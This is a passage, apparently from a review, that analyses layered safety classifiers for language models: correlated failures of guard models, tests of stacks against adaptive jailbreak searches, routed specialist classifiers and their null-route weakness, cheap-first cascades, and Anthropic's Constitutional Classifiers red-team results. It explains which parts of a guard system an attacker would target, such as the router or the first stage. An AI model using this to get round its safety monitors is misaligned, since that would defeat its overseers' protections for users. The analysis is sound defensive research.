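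Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. Their measure corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and they compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They warn that if people come to rely on models to check other models, the checkers may have the same blind spots.

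These results carry over to safety classifiers only in part. A classifier with two labels has only one wrong answer to give, so two classifiers that are both wrong always agree. What matters for a stack is whether they are wrong on the same inputs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes,

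n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄),

where k is the number of judges and ρ̄ is their average correlation. For nine judges this gives 2.2. No number of further judges with the same correlation could raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. A majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. In two similar tests the best judge beat the panel.

The effective number of votes describes majority voting. For the any-flag rule, it matters more that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence would predict less than one. Chen found a similar excess with 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), although a statistical model fitted to all their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 3%. Errors in the answer key can also inflate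 such figures, because every good model will "fail" on a mislabelled item. Safety test sets contain many debatable labels, so their results need the same caution.

Buying classifiers from different companies seems to reduce shared errors only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, and measured how often two models accepted the same false one. When they used one type of probe on the models' activations, pairs from different families had an average error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the rate at which both models accepted a false statement was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, that rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families. The identity explains why the effect is small, since correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors and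 the models' own error rates accounted for the rest. The joint error rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An operator would usually gain more by choosing accurate models than by choosing models from different families.

None of these studies involves an attacker or a safety policy. Their results make it implausible that guard models fail independently, but they don't show how strongly the failures would correlate on jailbreaks.

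### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested the premise directly. They point out that the literature recommends stacking safeguards without having measured whether any two of them fail on different inputs. They also argue that "failing together" can mean three things when an attacker adapts:

1. **The same behaviours are vulnerable.** The attacker works against each safeguard separately and writes new prompts for each. The question is whether the attacker obtains the same kinds of harmful content in both cases.
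2. **The same prompt gets through.** Both safeguards read one prompt and both let it pass. The joint-failure identity describes this case.
3. **The assembled stack is breached.** The attacker works against all the safeguards at once, as a real attacker would.

Two safeguards can fail on the same behaviours without failing on the same prompts. For example, an attacker might obtain every behaviour from each safeguard, but only with prompts that the other would have caught, so no single prompt would get past both.

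The stack had seven members. One was a guard model with 8 billion parameters that checked prompts and answers. Two were probes, one on a middle layer of the main model and one on an early layer. A likelihood filter blocked text to which the main model assigned low probability, and an anomaly filter checked for unusual tokens. The other two changed how the model answered. One was a system prompt that encouraged refusals, and the other, the aggregator, ran the model on several altered copies of the input and took a vote. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the filters and probes so that each blocked about 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions.

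They placed these safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 that is fairly easy to misuse, and repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more often. The attack was an automated search set up with knowledge of which safeguard was in use. It tried to make the model produce 100 harmful behaviours listed in a public benchmark, with three runs for each safeguard. A language model then graded whether the answers were harmful.

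#### Vulnerable behaviours

As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack several times on Vicuna with no safeguard. Pairs of these runs tended to succeed on the same behaviours, with an average correlation of 0.620. Because no safeguards were involved, this correlation reflects the attack, the behaviours and the grader. The correlation between two safeguards has to exceed this baseline before anyone can conclude that they share a particular weakness.

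No pair of classifiers clearly failed on different inputs. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, failure correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five were above the control, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates that make up the control differed by up to 0.094. The six pairs with the guard model had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110. These low values are not good evidence of diversity, because the guard model blocked nearly everything and had few failures that could coincide with another member's.

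The safeguards tended to fail on the same behaviours. Most pairs had a correlation near 0.6, whereas independent safeguards would have a correlation of zero. With no safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of behaviours. If two safeguards each left that rate unchanged and were independent, the attack would succeed against both on 55% of behaviours. At a correlation of 0.62, the identity gives 67%. The experiment gives no reason to think that any particular combination of mechanisms caused these shared failures.

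Most of the shared failure arose because some behaviours were easier to elicit from Vicuna than others, whichever defence was in place, as in Littlewood and Strigini's model. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour succeeded on the undefended model, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The same adjustment reduced the correlation by only 34% on Llama-2, so the size of the reduction depends on the model under attack.

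#### Prompts that several members see

To measure failures on the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every member the 800 final prompts from one replicate of the attacks. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, the same result as having no safeguard. Their correlation of 1 reflects this and is not evidence of a serious common blind spot. The anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard model 786.

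The high correlations among these four weak members therefore come partly from their strict thresholds. Lower thresholds would make them block more prompts, perhaps different ones for each member, but would also produce more false positives. The study doesn't show how diverse the members would be at lower thresholds.

A high block rate can overstate how much a classifier adds to a stack. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts collected for that model, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the probe hardly changed which attacks succeeded. An operator who tests a new member should therefore also run the same prompts with no safeguard, and count only the blocked prompts that produced harmful content in that run.

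#### The assembled stack

The complete stack let through 2.3% of attacks on Vicuna, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the other six members added no measurable protection against this attacker.

The six members without the guard model are more informative. Attacks on each member alone succeeded 65% to 75% of the time. If the members failed independently, multiplying those rates would give a success rate of about 14% against the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed made a more careful prediction of 47% by counting the behaviours on which the attacker had beaten all six separately. When they attacked the assembled stack, the success rate was 57%. The rate against the best single member, the aggregator, was 65%, so adding the other five safeguards lowered it by about 7 percentage points. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four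 pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the members, but chance in the search could explain part of it. Their prediction counts a behaviour as protected if even one of the separate attacks on it failed, and some attacks fail through bad luck. If two runs against no safeguard each succeeded on 74% of behaviours, with a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only 67%. The predictions for three of the four pairs were close to that, at 65% to 67%, while the measured rates for those pairs were 72% to 76%. Whatever the cause, operators who estimate the strength of a stack from separate tests of its members will probably overestimate it. On Llama-2, the measured rate for the six-member stack was also higher than predicted, at 6.3% rather than 1.3%.

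#### False refusals

The stack's 83% false-refusal rate was also higher than separate tests of its members suggested. Individual members refused between 8% and 39% of 100 harmless prompts, and at least one member refused 60% of them. That share would have been 81% if the members had refused independently, so their mistakes overlapped, which normally limits false refusals in an any-flag stack. But the assembled stack refused those 60 prompts and 23 that no member had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the two members that change how the model answers, which together caused refusals that neither caused alone and also changed the probes' inputs.

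These percentages don't describe ordinary traffic, because the 100 harmless prompts were written as counterparts to the harmful ones. The undefended model already refused 8 of them. On another set of harmless prompts, from a benchmark for excessive refusals, the stack refused 398 of 400, although the undefended model answered 84% of them. Removing the guard model barely reduced refusals. The six-member stack still refused 82% of the matched prompts and let through 57% of attacks, so a stack can be very inconvenient for users while offering little protection.

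#### A change of attacker

So far, the guard model looks like the only member worth keeping. Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the attacks on single members with a second attacker, a language model that tested a median of 24 prompts per behaviour instead of 720. These are the attack success rates for each member on Vicuna, together with the false refusals on the matched harmless prompts:

| Safeguard | First attacker | Second attacker | False refusals |
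|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal-encouraging prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The second attacker was much weaker against the undefended model, but it got past the guard model about six times as often as the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that about 81% of its attempts against the guard still failed. Against the undefended model, 78% failed, so the guard made little visible difference against this attacker, though it stopped nearly everything from the first. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the guard, because in their design an attack on a defended model starts from the results of the undefended run and so benefits from more search.

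The prompt that encourages refusals shows the opposite pattern. It did nothing against the first attacker but cut the second attacker's success from 22% to 7%. The two safeguards therefore have complementary strengths, which Littlewood and Strigini recommend looking for, and which an average over both attackers would partly hide. But an attacker who can choose between methods or mix them might still get past both safeguards, and the assembled stack was tested against only the first attacker. This pair would also produce many false refusals, since the refusal-encouraging prompt caused the most of any member.

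The result for pairs replicated better under the second attacker. The control correlation was 0.296, and only one of the 15 pairs without the guard model exceeded it, by 0.030. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the diversity of a set of safeguards depends on the attacker and the model being protected, as well as on the safeguards themselves.

#### How far the results reach

Both target models are small and date from 2023, and every attack was a single message. Current models refuse more reliably, so the exact rates probably don't apply to them. The labels are also noisy. When the automated grader was run twice on the same answer, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases, and a second grader agreed with it on 78% to 87% of a sample. This noise can't explain the difference between 74% and 3%, but it could easily hide small differences between pairs. The main result held when a human annotator's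 labels replaced the grader's wherever they were available. The control correlation fell from 0.620 to 0.594, and none of the 15 pairs without the guard model exceeded the control.

Correlations between failures are hard to measure when failures are rare. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded on only 15% of behaviours even with no safeguard, and the three estimates of the control ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. The method therefore works best on weak systems, but operators most need to measure these correlations in strong ones.

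The stack also contained only one guard model, so the study can't show whether two guard models miss the same jailbreaks. The closest evidence is Anthropic's test on fixed jailbreaks, in which adding a probe to a small classifier helped much more than combining two classifiers. This suggests that classifiers are more likely to fail on different inputs when they use different information. But a test on fixed jailbreaks may overstate how much a probe protects against attackers who adapt to it. The simpler middle-layer probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack blocked 89% of the plain harmful requests to Vicuna, but none of the 300 prompts that the attacker had adapted to it.

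## Routing each input to a specialist classifier

In a voting or stacking ensemble, every member has to classify messages on every subject. Routing gives each classifier a narrower task to learn, but the whole system then depends on the router, because a specialist can't flag a harmful message that was sent to a different classifier.

### The argument for specialists

Classifiers need different rules to detect different harms. For example, to catch an AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission, a classifier has to compare the agent's actions with what the user allowed, although the text contains nothing hateful or violent. Mo and colleagues use the term "task interference" for the compromises a single model has to make between these rules.

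Existing guard models have uneven strengths. *Poly-Guard* tested 19 of them in eight domains and found that a model that does well in one part of a domain usually does well in the rest of it. LLM Guard, for example, did well on several kinds of social media text. These differences among current models don't rule out the possibility that one model could learn every domain.

The guard that Choi and colleagues trained for finance, medicine and law is some evidence that a single model can handle both general and specialist prompts. They trained it on general and specialist data together. When they left out the specialist data, its F1 on specialist prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, and its average on public tests of general prompts fell slightly, from 85.7 to 85.1. If the two kinds of data had interfered with each other, leaving out the specialist data should have raised the general average.

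*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the related question of whether a model does better when it judges one rule at a time instead of a whole policy. Models were scored on how often they identified the right set of violated rules, or nearly the right set. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model improved from 23.6 to 52.4 when it judged rules separately, while GPT-5.5 improved only from 54.2 to 55.5. On policies whose rules don't depend on each other, GPT-5.5 fell from 70.7 to 64.5. Part of gpt-oss-safeguard's gain came from the one-rule version also organising the relevant parts of the policy in advance.

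Small models can sometimes handle long policies too. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard with 8 billion parameters reached 88.4% accuracy on policies of 51 to 100 rules, although it named exactly the right rules in only 77.2% of cases. Splitting up the work seems to help some guard models a lot and the strongest general models very little. Specialists are still worth considering because services usually want small, cheap models to check their traffic.

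### How RouteGuard works

Mo and colleagues built a system called RouteGuard to test the idea. Its five experts are copies of the smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and each is fine-tuned for one domain:

- agent safety
- cybersecurity, which includes copyright violations and sensitive information about organisations and governments
- physical harm, which includes weapons, drugs, self-harm, mental health crises, and abuse of children or animals
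- non-violent misconduct
- social risks, which include hate speech, political controversy, misinformation and sexual content

The router is also a fine-tuned Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Let V\*(x) be the set of categories that an input x really violates, and let Dᵢ be the set of categories that expert i covers. The router learns to produce

R\*(x) = {i : V\*(x) and Dᵢ have at least one category in common}.

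For a harmless input this set is empty, which is called the null route. In use, the router writes out a list of domains, such as "agent, cyber". The expert for each listed domain then returns the categories the input violates in that domain, or "none". The system returns the union of these categories and treats the input as safe if the union is empty.

The experts learn to return "none" for harmless inputs and for harmful inputs from other domains. A harmful message sent to the wrong expert will therefore usually pass as safe.

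The router can clear a message but can't block one, so the system blocks a message only if the router and at least one selected expert both classify it as harmful.

To train and test the system, Mo and colleagues assembled GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples from nine existing datasets. It covers 15 categories of harm. About half of the samples are harmful, and 35% of those violate more than one category. Three language models labelled 62% of the benchmark by unanimous agreement, and human annotators decided only the cases on which the models disagreed, although the paper describes the benchmark as human-annotated. The annotators would therefore not have corrected a mistake that all three models made.

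### Where RouteGuard gains

Mo and colleagues held out two of the nine sources to test how the system handles unfamiliar data, and divided the rest into training and test sets. The table compares RouteGuard, with its largest router, to the best fine-tuned single model on each measure. Category F1 pools all 15 categories and measures how well a system identifies the violated ones.

| Test | RouteGuard | Best single model |
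|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources, F1 for harmful inputs | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| Familiar sources, category F1 | 72.2 | 71.8 |
| Held-out sources, F1 for harmful inputs | 66.3 | 66.1 |
| Held-out sources, category F1 | 53.0 | 46.4 |

Routing made almost no difference to whether the system recognised harm in familiar sources. The best version of RouteGuard beat the best single model's accuracy by 0.04 percentage points, or about two inputs in a test set of roughly 5,200. The clearest gain was in naming categories on the held-out sources. This is more useful to a service that responds differently to different harms, for example by offering crisis resources after a message about self-harm, than to one that only blocks or delivers messages. Category F1 counts only harmful samples, so false flags on harmless inputs don't lower it.

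Routing looks better when all the systems compared are built from the same family of models. On the held-out sources, a single Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters had an F1 score of 36.9 for harmful inputs, compared with 66.3 for RouteGuard with a router of the same size. But a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 scored 66.1 without routing, so on this measure a different base model helped about as much as a router and five experts.

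Mo and colleagues also compared each expert with single models on the expert's own categories. These scores are F1 averaged over the categories in each domain:

| Domain | Expert (0.6B) | Single model (0.6B) | Single model (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
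| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |

Specialists outperform single models in some domains but not others. On agent safety, a small expert beat a single model more than ten times its size by 11 points. On non-violent misconduct, the single models did slightly better. On social risks, even an expert with 8 billion parameters scored 71.8, less than a single model half its size. This may be because hate speech, misinformation and sexual content have little in common, so training one expert on them involves much the same trade-offs as training a general classifier. An operator could therefore use specialists only for the domains where they help, and a general model for the rest.

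### Adding a new kind of harm

Specialists may also make a system easier to extend. If developers fine-tune a single model on a new kind of harm, it can become less accurate on the old ones. With RouteGuard, they can train a new expert and update the router without changing the existing experts.

Mo and colleagues simulated this by introducing the five domains one after another. They fine-tuned single models on each new domain. For RouteGuard, they trained a new expert each time and updated the router on 20% of the data from all the domains introduced so far. The single models became worse at identifying categories after these updates, while RouteGuard kept more of its performance.

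However, the router was still trained on examples from the earlier domains, and the paper doesn't describe doing the same for the single models. Some of RouteGuard's advantage may come from those examples, so a fairer test would give the single models the same 20% sample at each step. The old domains also still need retesting when the experts are frozen, because a router that has learned a sixth domain may make new mistakes on the first five.

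### How much depends on the router

Mo and colleagues also connected the same five experts to four simpler routers, one of which finds the most similar training conversations and copies their domains. With these routers, the system correctly labelled between 71.3% and 80.1% of inputs as safe or harmful, compared with 89.2% for RouteGuard with a 4-billion-parameter router. The experts were identical, so the whole loss of 9 to 18 percentage points came from routing. A single fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 87.4%, which is higher than the five experts achieved with any of the simpler routers.

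With RouteGuard's smallest router, which has 0.6 billion parameters, the system scored an F1 of 88.7 on harmful inputs, lower than the 89.8 scored by a single model of that size. Enlarging the router to 4 billion parameters raised the F1 to 91.5, but going to 8 billion brought no further gain. Larger experts helped little on average. An operator with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on the router, and test the router at least as strictly as any classifier behind it.

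A further experiment replaced the specialists with five general classifiers, trained on all categories from different random starting points. With the smallest router, picking two general classifiers for each input worked slightly better than RouteGuard on one of the category measures. With the 4-billion-parameter router, the specialists did better, while the general classifiers gained little. This makes sense because choosing well between experts helps only if they differ.

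### How router errors add up

A harmful input can get through a routed system in two ways: the router may fail to select the right expert, or that expert may miss the harm. Let r be the share of harmful inputs that the router sends to the right expert, and e the share that the expert catches when it sees them. If the wrong experts catch nothing, then

share of harmful inputs caught = r × e.

With r and e both at 95%, the system catches 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of harmful inputs. A single classifier that catches 93% does better, even though 93% is lower than both r and e. Out of 1,000 harmful inputs, the routed system misses about 98 and the single classifier misses 70. To match the single classifier with the same router, the experts would have to catch 97.9% of the harmful inputs they receive, and even perfect experts couldn't raise the total above 95%.

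This calculation assumes that the router's errors and the experts' errors are independent. Shared weaknesses help a routed system because the router and the expert both have to succeed, so a second failure on the same input does no further harm. They harm a stack, where each member is meant to catch what the others miss. If the router misdirects exactly the inputs that the expert would have missed anyway, the system catches 95%. Catching 93% would require a correlation of about 0.58 between the two kinds of error. RouteGuard's router and experts come from the same family of models, so a considerable correlation is plausible, but Mo and colleagues don't report one.

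Two other facts favour the routed system. The router has two chances to select a suitable expert when an input violates rules in two domains. Harmless inputs are also less likely to be blocked, because the router and an expert must both make a mistake. If the router sends 5% of harmless inputs to an expert, and the expert wrongly flags a fifth of those, the false-flag rate is 1%. The operator could then set the router to send more inputs to the experts, accepting some extra false flags in return for fewer misses. The single classifier's advantage of 2.75 percentage points might therefore shrink or disappear if both systems had the same false-flag rate.

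### The null route as a weak point

A router can mishandle a harmful input by sending it to the wrong expert or by choosing the null route, so that no expert examines it. The second mistake is probably more common. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested small models that name a category of harm, and found that their errors on harmful text were overwhelmingly answers of "safe" rather than wrong categories. These models were classifiers, but RouteGuard's router does a very similar job because it also chooses between several kinds of harm and none.

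Most traffic on a normal service is harmless, so the null route will handle most messages. This saves computation, but the system gathers almost no evidence about its worst errors. The operator can at least compare the two verdicts when an expert clears a message that the router had flagged, but a message sent down the null route gets no second verdict.

An adaptive attacker can concentrate on the routing decision. If all five experts read every message under the any-flag rule, a jailbreak would have to get past all of them. In a routed system, it has to fool only the router or the expert that the router selects, whichever is easier. The system is therefore never harder to evade than its router alone, however many specialists it has.

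Mo and colleagues did not test RouteGuard against an attacker who targets the router. One of GuardZoo's sources, WildGuardMix, includes jailbreaks, but these are fixed prompts that were not adapted to RouteGuard. Their other robustness test, on held-out sources, measures how the system handles unfamiliar data, not how it handles someone deliberately looking for its mistakes. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) found that harmful and harmless prompts used mostly the same experts inside the language model Mixtral, but a few experts were used clearly more for one group, so some safety-related behaviour may depend on a small part of such a model.

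### Repairs and their costs

#### Sending inputs to more experts

One fix is to let the router select several experts when it is unsure. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar choice in *RePolicy*. Their guard is a single model that picks policies from a library and then judges an AI agent's behaviour under them. During reinforcement learning, the share of cases in which it picked the correct policy rose from about 94.4% to 98.5%, while the average number of policies it picked rose from 1.9 to 3.2. Some of the improvement may come from picking more policies, but the guard rarely picked irrelevant policies added as decoys.

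If a router improved as much, and its experts caught 95% of the harmful inputs they received, the system would catch 93.6% of all harmful inputs, slightly more than the single classifier in the example. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the library always contains a policy that applies, so their result provides evidence about choosing between specialists but little about the null route.

Extra experts also require more computation, and they add false flags because a union of their outputs flags a message whenever any expert does. An operator could drop the router and run all five experts on every message. If each expert wrongly flagged 2% of harmless inputs, independently of the others, together they would flag 9.6%. RouteGuard's router doesn't save computation, since it has 4 billion parameters and the five experts have 3 billion in total, so it is only worth using if it reduces false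 flags. Mo and colleagues don't report how the five experts perform without the router, which would be the most useful comparison for an operator.

#### Keeping a general classifier on

A second fix is to run a general classifier on every message and let it block messages by itself. It would then still check harmful inputs sent to the null route. Suppose the general classifier catches 93% of harmful inputs and the routed system catches 90.25%. Together they would catch 99.3% if their misses were independent, but only 93% if the routed system missed everything the general classifier missed. The tests of other language models and safeguards suggest that their misses would overlap considerably.

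This repair makes attacks harder, because a jailbreak would have to get past both the general classifier and the routed system. But it also adds the general classifier's false flags and requires running another model on every input. Since a single model matched RouteGuard almost exactly on familiar sources, the operator should first check that the specialists still improve the results once the general classifier is running.

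#### Auditing the null route

A third repair is to send a random sample of null-route messages to all the experts. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the router sends 5% of the harmful ones and 95% of the harmless ones to the null route. The null route then carries about 949,000 harmless messages and 50 harmful ones. Auditing 1% of them would mean examining nearly 9,500 messages a day and finding, on average, one harmful message in the sample every two days. At the 9.6% false-flag rate from the five-expert example, the audit would also produce about 900 false flags a day for someone to review.

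Random audits therefore block very little harm. They are more useful for estimating how often the router makes this mistake, although a reliable estimate would take weeks at this rate. Testing the router on known harmful examples is much faster, but those examples may not resemble what attackers send. Audits can also reveal an attacker who keeps using the same trick. If someone sends 100 messages down the null route, a 1% audit has a 63% chance of examining at least one of them. Running the audit after delivering the answer avoids slowing the service down, but it can't prevent the attacker's first successes.

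### Choosing specialists without reading the message

An attacker can mislead a router only if the router's choice depends on something the attacker controls. Some systems choose their specialists in other ways. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for AI agents in which fixed conditions, mainly the type of event, decide which experts run. One expert checks users' messages for malicious instructions, another checks the results that tools return, and a third checks whether a sensitive action matches what the user wanted. All the eligible experts run in parallel, and the system uses the strictest verdict.

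MAS-Guard cut attack success rates by 71.5% to 86.3% across six benchmarks, compared with agents without guards. These reductions don't measure the benefit of fixed routing alone, because the full system also checks which agents may communicate and what each may do. Fixed conditions can't replace a router that sorts by subject, because a question about banking and a request for a violent story both arrive as user messages and differ only in content.

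Liang and Liao (2026), in *LS-Guard*, choose the specialist according to which language model the guard protects, because models have different weaknesses. One model may refuse a question about money laundering that another answers in harmful detail, so the guard needs to be stricter for the second. To find these differences, they gave harmful prompts to six models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, and had three other language models label the answers. Human reviewers judged 94.5% of a sample of 100 labels to be correct, although agreement among the reviewers was only moderate.

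The experts in LS-Guard are adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a larger model whose original weights stay fixed. A central adapter learns from the data for all the protected models, and each protected model m also has an adapter of its own. Where adapters are attached, the guard computes

output = Wx + γ · central(x) + (1 − γ) · specific_m(x),

where x is the input to that part of the network, W holds the fixed weights, and γ sets the balance between the two adapters. One penalty in training discourages the adapters from learning the same thing, and another keeps the central adapter close to its starting point. The guard worked best with γ near 0.7, so that most of the weight was on the central adapter.

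Unlike the gate in the 1991 mixture of experts, γ doesn't depend on the message. The service selects the adapter based on which model it is protecting, so the choice is always right and no wording can change it. There is also no null route, since the central adapter and one specific adapter process every input. This gives LS-Guard something like a general classifier that is always on, but both adapters work inside one model and produce one verdict, so an attacker only has to fool that combined model.

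LS-Guard's gains were modest on data like the training set. Its F1 was 0.890 when protecting GPT-3.5, compared with 0.870 for the best other guard. It led by 0.003 for three other protected models, and another guard did slightly better for Mistral and Claude. On three unfamiliar test sets, LS-Guard beat the best other guard by 0.012 to 0.043. Training without the specific adapters lowered F1 by 0.016 to 0.033, and training without the central adapter lowered it by 0.023 to 0.034, so both parts seem to contribute.

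Liang and Liao also tested only on fixed test sets, with no attacker adjusting prompts after seeing the guard's verdicts. LS-Guard avoids the risk that an attacker misleads a router, but their tests don't show whether its adapters are harder to fool than an ordinary classifier.

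## Cascades that screen cheaply first

A large classifier that reads every message uses most of its computation on messages that are obviously harmless. An escalation cascade uses a small classifier to clear those and runs the large one only on the rest. The small classifier resembles a router with a null route, because it can clear a message on its own but can't block one.

### How a cascade decides

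Let s₁(x) and s₂(x) be the scores of the cheap and the expensive classifier, with thresholds τ₁ and τ₂.

1. The first stage computes s₁(x) for every message. If s₁(x) ≤ τ₁, the service treats the message as safe, and the second stage never runs.
2. If s₁(x) > τ₁, the second stage computes s₂(x), and the service blocks the message if s₂(x) > τ₂.

A false alarm in the first stage only causes the second stage to run, so the operator can set the threshold τ₁ low enough to flag 5% or 10% of all traffic. That rate would be intolerable if every flag led to a refusal.

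Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate the cost per message as

total cost = c₁ + f × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless messages that the first stage escalates. They ignore harmful messages because these are a negligible share of real traffic. Suppose that the first stage costs 1% of the main model's computation, the second costs 25%, and the first escalates 5% of traffic. The total is 1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.25%, compared with 25% for running the second stage on everything.

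The saving comes with some extra misses. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful messages and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%. The table compares this with other uses of the same two classifiers, assuming that their misses are independent and that the second wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages.

| Arrangement | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages refused | Computation |
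|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier alone | 95% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Escalation cascade | 93.1% | at most 0.1% | 2.25% |
| Stack | 99.9% | at least 5% | 24.75% |

An attacker has to get past both classifiers in the stack but only one in the cascade. Suppose a new way of writing requests cuts the first stage's catch rate from 98% to 40%. The stack still catches 97% of these requests, but the cascade catches only 38%, and even a perfect second stage couldn't raise that above 40%.

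As in a routed system, the cascade catches more when both classifiers tend to miss the same content. If the second classifier would have missed everything the first one misses, the cascade catches the full 95%.

A cascade can even be more accurate than its stronger classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues often observed this when the first stage had a low threshold. They think this happens because the two classifiers make different errors, so the first stage removes many of the messages the second would wrongly flag and few of those it would rightly flag. The operator can then lower the second stage's threshold and catch more harm at the same false-flag rate. They warn that the advantage may disappear against an attacker who finds the first stage easier to fool.

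### From the first Constitutional Classifiers to the second

The best-documented cascade in use is Anthropic's. It grew out of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which was built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. The system was a stack of two classifiers, either of which could stop the exchange. One checked the prompt, and the other checked the answer as Claude wrote it.

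Attackers in Anthropic's tests try to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None of them got answers to all ten target questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. One apparent success came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

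That prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use. An improved version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. According to Anthropic, participants in a bounty programme for breaking the first-generation system found one universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues describe three changes in the 2026 system:

- **One classifier for both sides.** Attackers had found ways to make the prompt and the answer each look harmless when read alone. An "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the two separate classifiers.
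- **A cascade.** A smaller exchange classifier screened everything and escalated about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The smaller model cost a third as much per message, but it had to read every message, so it accounted for about 77% of the total cost.
- **A probe as the first stage.** A linear probe on Claude's internal activations replaced the smaller classifier. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system combines the probe's score with that of a text classifier, using the weighted average of log-odds described earlier.

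Anthropic invited red-teamers to attack each design for rewards. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack method got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Computation (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
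| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

#### Computation and refusals

The cascade uses much less computation than the 2025 design because the probe adds almost none and the text classifier runs on only about one exchange in eighteen. Newer classifier models and more efficient software also account for some of the reduction. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computation if it were used with Claude Opus 4.

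How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about 32%. The probe system also refused slightly more than the two designs just before it. All four rates are low enough that the main benefit of the final step was using less compute.

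#### Red-teaming

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no method of getting answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, because the red-teamers attacked the complete cascade and could adjust to its refusals.

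This result is much weaker evidence that the final system is harder to break than the earlier ones. At the older design's discovery rate, 198,000 attempts would yield an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities, and would yield one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate for the cascade of two text classifiers, they would yield one or none about half the time. Anthropic also changed the test conditions for both cascades by raising the maximum reward, giving participants sample questions with marking schemes, and replacing four of the eight questions. The first two changes should have helped the attackers, so the comparison may understate the progress since 2025.

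The exchange classifier and the first cascade had almost the same rate of discovered vulnerabilities, about 0.009 per thousand attempts. Screening therefore caused no visible loss of robustness, although the two rates are based on only seven vulnerabilities and the cascade used newer models. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks that it had missed for the cascade of two text classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

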